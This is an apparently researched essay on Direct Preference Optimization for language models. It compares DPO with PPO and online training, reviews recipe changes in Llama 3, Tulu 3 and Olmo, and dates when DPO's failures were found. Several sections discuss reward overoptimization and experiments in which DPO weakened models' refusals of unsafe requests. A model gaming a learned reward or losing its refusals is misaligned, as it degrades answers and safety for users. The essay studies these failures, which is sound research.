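| Anthropic's dialogues: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF: answers judged safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS: introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests: competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

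PPO did modestly better than DPO on dialogue. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. On competition programming, after one epoch of DPO, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved no problems.

The collapse looks like the catastrophic displacement that Razin and colleagues suspected in mathematics. But Xu and colleagues did not report how the probability of the preferred programs changed, so this is a guess. The comparison is also uneven, because DPO learned from programs already in the dataset while PPO tested programs the model had just written.

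Iterative DPO on APPS is a fairer test because the model wrote its own programs and the labels from the test cases were almost perfect. DPO still lowered the score on introductory problems at all three model sizes. When the model found no correct program, though, the preferred answer came from the dataset, so some pairs were still partly off-policy.

DPO reached 95.8% on safety only after extra SFT and data filtering. Starting from a model with only general SFT, it reached 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same start. Extra SFT on safe answers raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. This fits the later refusal experiments, in which training on pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers made models refuse less.

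PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the paper's improvements, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes raised the score to 44.4%: rescaling the learning signal within each batch, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. This 26-point gain was larger than PPO's final 10-point lead over iterative DPO, so a comparison with poorly tuned PPO could easily have favored DPO. That is a reason for caution about the PPO results in the original DPO paper.

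Xu and colleagues also give a proof that every policy PPO can find minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't be found by PPO. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two answers 50% each and a third answer 0%, and the only preference pair has the first answer preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its lowest as long as the second answer has no probability, even if the third has 90%. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite for a policy that gave the third answer any probability. The example is a little artificial, because language models give every answer some probability. However, in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 11% to 23%.

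Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the gap between the two methods for a general chat model. They started from the 13B Tulu 2 SFT model, used the same labelled pairs for both methods, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks in six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
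| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but lower on truthfulness (by 2.5). The PPO models were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

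The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average score on UltraFeedback only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a five-point gain in grade-school mathematics.

In discussing Llama 3 8B, Ivison and colleagues write that DPO performed better than PPO, but their table lists DPO at 64.1 and PPO at 64.9. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites their paper as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. But on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO led by 1.2 points, which tied for its largest lead.

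### The same loss with fresh answers

To measure how much of PPO's advantage comes from newly sampled answers, researchers have to keep the loss the same. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* came close to this by December 2023. DPO with newly sampled answers earned higher rewards than DPO on fixed data and did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its judgments as ground truth. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online runs, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. Both kinds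 of run used IPO's loss.

For both online and offline policies, quality rose and then fell as the policy drifted from the SFT model. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the team tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one combination of these settings for the online runs.

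Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it sees more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the same answers and labels in a different order. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it closed most of the gap with online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers need not come from the latest version of the model.

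Better answers did not help much either. Offline training barely improved on the SFT model when the best online policy wrote both answers in every pair. It worked much better when the SFT model wrote at least one of them. One possible explanation is that DPO-style training mostly corrects what a model is inclined to write, so comparing two answers the model would never give does little to correct it.

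The preferred answers lost probability in both online and offline runs, though they lost more offline. This displacement therefore can't, on its own, distinguish good training from bad. The contrast between two answers didn't cause online training's advantage, which persisted on most of the datasets when Tang and colleagues trained models only to imitate the better answer of each pair.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) brought the comparison closer to current practice in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the answer-writing copy of the model received the latest parameters. Their reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it exceeds the group's average, so it needs no critic.

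A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model ranked the chat answers. An older version of GPT-4 was the judge for the last two columns.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
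| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

The offline run also used the model's own answers, all generated before training began, so the difference between it and online DPO comes from those answers becoming outdated as the model trained. Offline DPO scored 5 points lower in mathematics and 30 points lower on AlpacaEval. With fresh answers, DPO did about as well as GRPO. For mathematics, generating new answers every 100 updates was enough, with a score of 58.9%.

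The size of the chat result may not carry over to other training runs, because the chat training used only 1,000 prompts over 1,500 updates. Offline DPO therefore had to reuse the same prompts many times, and it had already deteriorated under such reuse in earlier experiments. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) found the same pattern on Reddit summaries. The model kept improving over five rounds of DPO with new answers each round, but five epochs on the first round's answers soon stopped helping and then made it worse.

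These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of iterative DPO on programming. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the model had produced no correct answer, whereas Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues also generated new answers much more often than a few complete rounds would allow. Either difference might explain their better results, but neither paper tests this.

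It is a little surprising that fresh answers help, since the model that labels them was trained on the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests this is because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, while offline DPO has to search directly for a good policy among a larger set.

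### Different losses on the same data

If stale answers account for much of the problem, changing only the loss shouldn't help much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss, including IPO, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each alternative had five training runs on pairs made from the model's own answers to grade-school math problems.

None of the alternative losses beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. The best, ORPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but this gain was not significant because DPO's own runs had a spread of more than two points and the test applied a strict correction for 19 comparisons. The experiment rules out a large and reliable benefit for most of these losses, but a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. It also measures only accuracy, not whether a loss keeps answers short or protects preferred answers in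 chat.

A version of GRPO reached 58.0% on the same problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO in Li's main comparison. SFT on the correct solutions reached 54.4%, ahead of every preference method in that comparison. On harder competition problems, the five methods Li tested scored within about half a point of each other. Li had no GRPO results for the larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so GRPO's nine-point lead over DPO may not hold for them.

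Results for SimPO, an alternative loss, show that a single test can be misleading. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length and adds a fixed target margin between the two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most developers. In Li's experiments, it was the worst preference loss at 1.5B (38.7%) but the best method at 7B, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

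### What the release reports changed

Zephyr's recipe used the original DPO loss, answers from other models and three epochs of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the Allen Institute for AI's *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* describe recipes that differ from it. The last column of the table shows whether a report connects a change to a failure described above or the change merely happens to address one.

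| Model | Change | Reason given | Connected to a known failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Added an SFT term on preferred answers | Keeps formatting intact and stops preferred answers losing probability | Yes, displacement |
| Llama 3 | Left formatting tokens out of the loss | Models repeated their endings or stopped abruptly | No, Meta reports a separate problem |
| Llama 3 | Used the newest preference data in each of six rounds | Keeps the data close to what the model currently writes | Partly, as a guard against off-policy data |
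| Llama 3 | Discarded pairs of similar quality | None | No |
| Tulu 3 | Divided log-ratios by answer length | Best average score, and should reduce length bias | Yes, length |
| Tulu 3 | Trained for one epoch | Best average score | No |
| Tulu 3 | Included the model's own answers in some pairs | Better average score | No |
| Olmo 3 | Controlled for length in the preference data | Preferred answers were often the longer ones | Yes, length |

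Meta's SFT term is the clearest response to a published failure, because Meta's report cites *Smaug*, the February 2024 paper that described the fall in the probability of preferred answers. The term adds 0.2 times the negative log-probability of the preferred answer to the loss. In the worked example, policies A and B both had a DPO loss of 0.371, although B made the preferred answer much less likely. If the answer has 20 tokens and the SFT term averages over them, the total loss is 0.741 for A and 0.821 for B, so training now favours A.

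Meta masked the tokens that mark the start and end of a turn to address a problem the academic papers had not covered. These tokens appear in both answers in a pair, so DPO tries to make them more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict disturbed the endings of the model's answers. The report gives no figures for any of these changes, so readers cannot tell how much each one helped.

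Discarding pairs with similar responses might also have reduced displacement, though Meta's annotators rated how much better one answer was, not how alike the two texts were. Meta applied the same filter to its reward model's training data, and its report predates CHES filtering by three months.

PPO was part of Meta's recipe for the April 2024 models, but the July report describes it only as something the team explored. Meta reported that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. This contradicts the academic comparisons, but Meta used a modified DPO that received new data in every round, which is much closer to the semi-online training that later matched GRPO.

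### Tulu 3 and length normalisation

The Tulu 3 team published enough of its tests for readers to check the reasons it gave. It tried several methods on an early version of the model, using UltraFeedback as the preference data.

| Method | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| DPO, with Zephyr's settings | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO, better of two settings | 1 | 55.5 |
| SimPO, better of two settings | 1 | 52.9 |
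| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The recipe that had made DPO popular now left the model slightly worse than it was without preference training. Part of the reason may be that the new base model was stronger than many of the models that had written UltraFeedback's answers.

The winning loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

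$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Long answers no longer gain more than short ones when every token's log-probability rises by the same amount. Dividing by length also explains the large β. For a 100-token answer, β = 5 gives each token the same weight as β = 0.05 would in ordinary DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between two terms, so both answers can still lose probability.

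The experiments in *Tulu 3* don't show that normalisation caused the improvement. The team tried six settings of the normalised loss but only one of ordinary DPO, which it never ran for just one epoch. With everything else the same, cutting training from three epochs to one raised the normalised version's score by 3.9 points. Much of the apparent advantage may therefore come from stopping sooner, as the overoptimization experiments would suggest, though the paper does not make that connection.

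The preference data also grew. The final mix for the 8B model had 271,409 pairs, compared with about 64,000 in UltraFeedback. In 19,444 of them, one answer came from the Tulu 3 SFT model and the other from a different model. Adding such pairs improved the average score, consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding about including the SFT model's answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes this mixture as a compromise between the benefits of on-policy data and practical limits, since the developer generates the answers once, before training starts. The answers therefore become less like the model's own output as it changes during training.

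The team chose DPO over PPO because it took less machine time. In a later test with the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one, or about 14 times as much machine time. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and accepted that more effort might have put PPO ahead. Several of the same researchers had found PPO better by 0.7 points five months earlier, but evidently did not think a lead of that size justified the extra machine time.

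### DPO beside checkable rewards

Tulu 3 used PPO after DPO, in a stage the team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model answers questions with known solutions or follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A correct response receives a reward of 10 and any other receives 0, with the usual KL penalty for drift. About 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and precise instructions.

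A reward of this kind avoids some problems with preference pairs, because the program that computes it hasn't been trained to favor long answers and it checks the model's own output. But the program can't determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers still need preferences for that kind of writing. DPO therefore took a narrower place in the recipe, between SFT and reinforcement learning.

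The Allen Institute kept that order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO followed by RLVR, with GRPO replacing PPO for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team searched again for a DPO learning rate and settled on 2 × 10⁻⁶ for that model, ten times the rate for the 70B Tulu 3. *Olmo 3*, from December 2025, places preference training between SFT and reinforcement learning in both its Instruct models and its Think models, which are built for long reasoning. Its RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

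Hugging Face also kept using DPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) avoided Hugging Face's released SmolLM2 chat models in its experiments because they had already been trained with DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) call DPO and GRPO the standard methods for this part of training.

The evidence for late 2026 is thinner. In October, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the OLMo 2 recipe of SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR, using the Allen Institute's own scripts. That month, *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared training stages in existing models, including DPO versions of Zephyr, OLMo 2 and a later Olmo model. Researchers still treat DPO as a normal stage of training, but these models all came out before 2026, so the two papers don't show what developers choose for new ones.

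DPO therefore remained part of prominent open recipes until at least the end of 2025, usually followed by reinforcement learning. Determining whether it was still the default a year later would require counting 2026 releases, and the count would depend on how strictly DPO is defined. Tulu 3's length-normalised loss is not DPO in its original form, and Llama 3's loss, which adds a term and masks some tokens, is a borderline case.

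## Dating the delay between adoption and discovery

Developers had been copying the original DPO recipe for months before Llama 3 and Tulu 3 came with fixes to it. The length of the delay between adoption and discovery depends on which events count as each, and several of the candidates fall within about two weeks of each other in October 2023.

The delay also depends on how one dates a paper. Azar and colleagues first posted the DeepMind warning on 18 October 2023, in the middle of the Zephyr releases. Wills and colleagues, in their 2026 reference list, date it to 2024, when a conference published it, which would put it well after Zephyr. The timeline below therefore uses first public versions, and gives the exact day where a submission history, package index, change log or date stamp records one.

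| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | OpenAI researchers measure overoptimization in classical RLHF |
| Late May 2023 | DPO paper |
| 2 August 2023 | TRL 0.5.0 adds a DPO trainer |
| By 9 October 2023 | Hugging Face uploads the weights of Zephyr 7B Alpha |
| 18 October 2023 | DeepMind researchers warn that DPO's KL penalty can fail |
| 25 October 2023 | Zephyr paper |
| November 2023 | Tulu 2 paper, with answer lengths before and after DPO |
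| 22 December 2023 | TRL 0.7.5 adds the IPO loss |
| February 2024 | *Smaug* reports that preferred answers lose probability |
| March 2024 | Controlled experiments on length |
| June 2024 | Controlled experiments on overoptimization |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 report, with an SFT term added to DPO |
| October 2024 | Experiments in which displacement makes models refuse less |
| November 2024 | Tulu 3 report, with length-normalised DPO for one epoch |

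The two TRL dates come from an index of Python packages run by CERN. Zephyr has two dates because Hugging Face released two models. The paper of 25 October describes the later one, Zephyr Beta. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha* calls the earlier one the first of the series and names DPO as its training method. In Alpha's change log (Hugging Face, 2023), the upload of the trained weights comes just before an edit dated 9 October. The team was still editing the model card on 10 October and uploaded a tokenizer on 11 October, so most people probably couldn't use the model until a day or two after the weights were uploaded.

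### Four intervals

We use four terms to measure the delay. Adoption is the release of Zephyr Alpha, the first public DPO model that other developers went on to copy. A warning is a published argument that DPO itself can go wrong. A controlled demonstration is an experiment in which researchers train models to study a failure and vary a possible cause. A changed recipe is a released model whose makers altered DPO in a way that addresses the failure.

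| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper to adoption | DPO paper | Zephyr Alpha | About 19 weeks |
| Adoption to warning | Zephyr Alpha | DeepMind paper | 9 days |
| Adoption to demonstration | Zephyr Alpha | Falling probability (*Smaug*) | About 4 months |
| | Zephyr Alpha | Length | About 5 months |
| | Zephyr Alpha | Overoptimization | About 8 months |
| | Zephyr Alpha | Harm from displacement | About 12 months |
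| Demonstration to changed recipe | Falling probability (*Smaug*) | Llama 3 | About 5 months |
| | Length | Tulu 3 | About 8 months |
| | Overoptimization | Tulu 3 | About 5 months |

TRL had no DPO trainer for about the first nine of the 19 weeks before adoption, and had one for the other ten. The table measures delays from the first influential model, when only a few groups were using DPO. If adoption instead means that DPO had become the default for open models, the evidence supports dating it to the first half of 2024. *Smaug*, the length experiments and the overoptimization experiments all appeared in those same six months, so by this stricter definition there was hardly any delay for three of the four demonstrations.

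The DeepMind paper's warning came nine days after the Zephyr Alpha weights were released and seven days before the Zephyr paper. Neither interval means much, because the two groups were evidently working in parallel. A theory paper with its own experiments takes longer than nine days to write, so the DeepMind group can't have been reacting to Zephyr's success. Tunstall and colleagues cite neither the DeepMind paper nor OpenAI's 2022 study of overoptimization.

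They could easily have missed the warning in the DeepMind paper even if they had come across the paper. Its abstract is mostly about a new general objective and refers only to "potential pitfalls" of RLHF and DPO. The argument about unanimous preferences is in the body. Azar and colleagues posted a revision on 22 November and could have added the warning then, but both versions have the same file size, so the changes were probably small.

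The date of the first measured harm is less certain than the table suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* reports falls in mathematics and HellaSwag scores in its March 2024 revision, but the paper first appeared in December 2023. If the December version already included those results, someone had measured a harm of DPO about two months after Zephyr Alpha's release.

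### Repairs before explanations

Papers that reported a problem with DPO usually proposed a remedy too. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in the same paper as their warning, and Park and colleagues published their length penalty alongside the evidence that DPO needed one. Of the six earlier papers on falling probability that Razin and colleagues list, three also proposed an SFT term to counter it.

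TRL added IPO 65 days after the DeepMind paper appeared. The contributor was again kashif, presumably Rasul of the Zephyr team, so at least one of Zephyr's makers had probably noticed the warning by December 2023. The same release added conservative DPO, which assumes that a small share of the labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, the optimal gap at β = 0.1 is about 22 instead of infinite. Hugging Face's release notes listed both losses as enhancements and described IPO as giving "a better generalization of DPO algorithm". A user reading them would not have learned that DPO had a proven flaw.

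Although IPO was available as an option, none of the later recipes from Meta and the Allen Institute described above used it.

Meta described its fix for displacement, an SFT term, in July 2024, three months before Razin and colleagues showed that displacement could undo a model's refusals and identified the pairs responsible. *Smaug* had already given Meta enough evidence to act. Tulu 3's change from three epochs to one also fits the overoptimization experiments of June 2024, but the team explained it by its own benchmark scores, so the five months in the table may not be a response time.

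Despite all this, DPO remains a standard tool. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* still includes it among the stable trainers, along with SFT, reward modelling and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. A method can qualify as stable because many people use it or because it takes little work to maintain. ORPO, an alternative to DPO, remains in the experimental part of the library.

### Were the failures "later found"?

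Someone can predict a failure, notice it in passing, measure it or explain it, and for DPO these often happened in different years. The usual short history, in which developers adopted DPO and researchers later found its flaws, doesn't distinguish between these four kinds of knowledge.

| Failure | Predicted | Seen in passing | Measured | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty too weak | October 2023 | October 2023, as overfitting in Zephyr | June 2024 | October 2023, for the optimum of the loss |
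| Longer answers | 2022, for RLHF | May 2023, in sample answers | November 2023, then controlled tests in March 2024 | Partly, from March 2024 |
| Overoptimization | 2020 and 2022 for RLHF, asked about for DPO in May 2023 | May 2023, as a dip in win rate | June 2024 | Partly, in June 2024 |
| Falling probability of preferred answers | No early prediction identified | November 2023, as falling implicit rewards | February 2024 | Partly, in July and October 2024 |

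Overoptimization was the best anticipated of the four failure modes. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported that summaries improved and then got worse as they optimized a model harder against a learned reward. The DPO researchers knew that project well, since they trained on its preference labels, and they asked in their paper whether the dip in their dialogue results was the same effect. Two of them helped answer that question 13 months later.

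"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" raised overoptimization as a question in its limitations section but did not predict that it would be a problem. The paper also asked whether the method would work on much larger models, and for chat it did. A reader in 2023 had no way to tell which of these questions pointed to a real problem. The one about overoptimization stands out only in hindsight, so it doesn't show that everybody should have known.

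The precedents from RLHF were also less clear at the time than they look now. As late as March 2024, Park and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether overoptimization carried over to DPO, because overoptimization was hard to define without an explicit reward model. In June, Rafailov and colleagues still called the effect puzzling "in some sense".

Long answers were a known complaint before DPO existed. Park and colleagues cite a 2022 account by Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI of verbosity in a model trained with human feedback. In November 2023, about a month after Zephyr Alpha and some four months before Park and colleagues' paper, Ivison and colleagues reported that DPO had lengthened Tulu 2's answers. Park and colleagues added evidence that the models' answers were far longer than those in their training data, and tested how limiting length affects quality.

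The Tulu 2 figures understandably alarmed few people. On the same AlpacaEval questions, GPT-4's average answer had grown from 1,090 characters in the June 2023 version to 2,041 in the November version. A 13-billion-parameter model from the PPO-trained Xwin family averaged 2,748, slightly more than Zephyr. Tulu 2's answers after DPO averaged about 1,400. A developer comparing models that autumn would have seen long answers from nearly every model and had little reason to blame DPO in particular.

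The falling probability of preferred answers fits the phrase "later found" best. All six of the earlier papers that Razin and colleagues list report seeing the fall in training, and none of the 2023 sources predicts it. Yet a reader could have worked out from the loss formula alone that it might happen. Judging by Lambert's advice to readers in November 2023, people who trained these models probably also knew the symptom well before anyone studied it.

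Nobody seems to have expected a fall in probability to cause harm. It is harmless when it moves a model from one good answer to another, but it is a safety problem when it cuts the model's refusals of unsafe requests by half. The first evidence of that came a year after Zephyr.

Signs of the problem with the weak KL penalty appeared at once but were misread. On 18 October 2023, Azar and colleagues predicted that it would lead to overfitting, and a week later Tunstall and colleagues reported strong overfitting in Zephyr. They had observed much of what the theory predicted, but concluded from their chat benchmarks that it did no harm. Tulu 2 then copied Zephyr's three epochs. The Allen Institute's next main recipe, Tulu 3, dropped that setting only in November 2024, 13 months after Zephyr Alpha.

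### The cost of seeing a gain and a harm

A small team could train a model with DPO and see the gain in its scores the same day. Each Zephyr experiment took two to four hours on 16 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. The two chat benchmarks have 965 questions in total, and GPT-4 judges the answers.

Mapping overoptimization took much more evaluation. Rafailov and colleagues trained 63 configurations and compared 256 summaries from each with the summaries in the dataset. They also tested four intermediate checkpoints. If GPT-4 judged every configuration at all four checkpoints and at the end of training, it made 63 × 5 × 256 = 80,640 comparisons, more than 80 times the number of questions in Zephyr's two benchmarks. Each comparison probably cost less, since Reddit summaries are much shorter than chat answers.

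Showing that the pattern is general took more comparisons, but a single run with five checkpoints needs only 1,280, which is close to the number the Zephyr team used on one model. In May 2023, the DPO paper had already tested a model repeatedly during training and found the dip.

A slight dip in win rate is hard to interpret from a single run because the measurement is noisy. With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 4.4. The win rate would have to fall by almost nine points before the drop exceeded two standard errors. Comparing the checkpoints on the same prompts helps somewhat. To detect a three-point fall with the same confidence, a developer would need about 2,200 prompts at each checkpoint and would have to spend a fair amount on judging.

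The Zephyr team looked for harm from longer training by comparing nine schedules, with one to three epochs of SFT followed by one to three of DPO. The MT-Bench scores ranged only from 6.98 to 7.26. A benchmark with 160 questions can't separate scores that close together, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped much without a better measure.

Other harms were easier to detect than the gain. Calculating the DPO loss already requires the log-probability of every preferred answer, so recording whether it falls takes no extra computation, and counting the characters in an answer takes very little. Working out whether these changes mattered was harder. For length, that requires a judge that can separate quality from wordiness, and AlpacaEval's length correction arrived only in the spring of 2024, at about the same time as the length paper.

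Razin and colleagues' single-word experiments must have taken far less compute than training Zephyr. Their refusal experiment took more, but a developer could have found the same problem by testing a model on a set of unsafe requests before and after DPO.

The 2023 papers included one test of this general kind. Ivison and colleagues tested the 7B Tulu 2 model on ToxiGen, which measures hateful remarks, and the share of toxic answers fell from 7.0% to 0.5% after DPO. ToxiGen doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but the result suggests why a careful team might have thought safety was under control.

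The difference in resources required was real for overoptimization but fairly small for length and displacement. The difference in available tests was bigger. Every developer had the same two benchmarks for detecting improvements in chat, but no comparable standard test existed for the ways DPO might make a model worse, so someone had to think of each possible failure before anyone could test for it.

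The length experiments support this reading. Park and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original DPO paper, used its published code, mostly at the default settings, with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and dialogue data. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. They could have run almost the whole study in the summer of 2023, before any popular model used DPO. A lack of tools therefore doesn't explain the delay, though I would not call it negligence, since researchers have many questions to choose from.

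### Objections to the intervals

Papers appear after the discoveries they describe, so the intervals overstate how long the failures were unknown. Researchers who published in March may have known their main result in January, and may have told colleagues then. Adoption dates lag too, since the first Zephyr weights were uploaded under the name "mistral-7b-dpo-v0.4", which suggests earlier attempts. But Zephyr was a quick project and the failure studies were larger, so the true delays were probably shorter than the table shows, perhaps by a month or two.

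For most developers, however, the publication date is what matters. Someone fine-tuning a model at a small company in January 2024 could not see the unpublished findings of a group at Stanford or Princeton. They could have read the Tulu 2 paper and Lambert's newsletter, and would have concluded that DPO makes answers somewhat longer and that falling rewards are nothing to worry about.

Another objection is that DPO's wide use drew the scrutiny. Park and colleagues justify their study partly by DPO's popularity, and Razin and colleagues begin by noting that developers increasingly use such methods. If researchers look for failures in methods because they are popular, nearly every popular method will have failures found after its adoption, however careful its users were. SLiC-HF came out in the same months as DPO, but almost nobody adopted it. It overoptimizes about as badly as DPO, and Rafailov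 and colleagues showed this only when they tested it beside DPO in June 2024.

This objection seems largely right, and it limits what the order of events can prove. It doesn't apply to the DeepMind warning, which came before DPO was popular. The theoretical work didn't depend on DPO being widely used, perhaps because a proof takes so few resources compared with a large set of training runs. But developers had good reason to doubt whether a result about three or four possible answers would matter for a language model, and the theory alone couldn't resolve that doubt.

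Some of these failures were mild or fixable. Displacement often does no harm in ordinary chat. Developers can shorten answers by changing the data or the loss, and limit overoptimization by stopping training sooner. In the Tulu 3 team's tests, Zephyr's settings scored about two points below the best recipe, a modest loss but worth fixing. None of the release reports shows a public model losing its refusals through DPO, but most didn't test for it.

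The delay probably did modest harm, producing several months of chat models that were wordier than necessary and some that were trained for too long. The harm was limited by luck as well as by the method. The refusal experiment used ordinary DPO on data that a developer might plausibly have collected, and the delay would have been just as long if the consequences had been worse.

### What one case can measure

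DPO is a single case, which is not enough to estimate what share of new training methods spread before anyone has demonstrated their main failures. Even if DPO were a random draw from all new training methods, which is a generous assumption, and every share were considered equally likely at the start, one positive case would leave a 95% range of 16% to 99%.

People discuss DPO because it was popular and its failures are well documented, so it is not a randomly chosen example of a training method. Collections of such cases leave out methods whose flaws remain undiscovered, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. They also leave out methods that somebody tested thoroughly and dropped before they spread, which makes delays look more common than they are. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

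The demonstrations of the four failures are not independent. They all concern the same loss, often use the same datasets and models, and share some researchers. The June 2024 experiments built directly on the length paper. If DPO had been less popular, all four demonstrations would probably have come later.

To estimate a rate, a study would have to choose which preference-training methods to include before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every one published in 2023. It would need one definition of adoption for all of them, since DPO's delay changes by several months depending on whether adoption is dated to Zephyr Alpha or to the first half of 2024. It would also have to include methods with no known failure and record how long people had used them, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Without those methods, the study would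 cover only failures already found.
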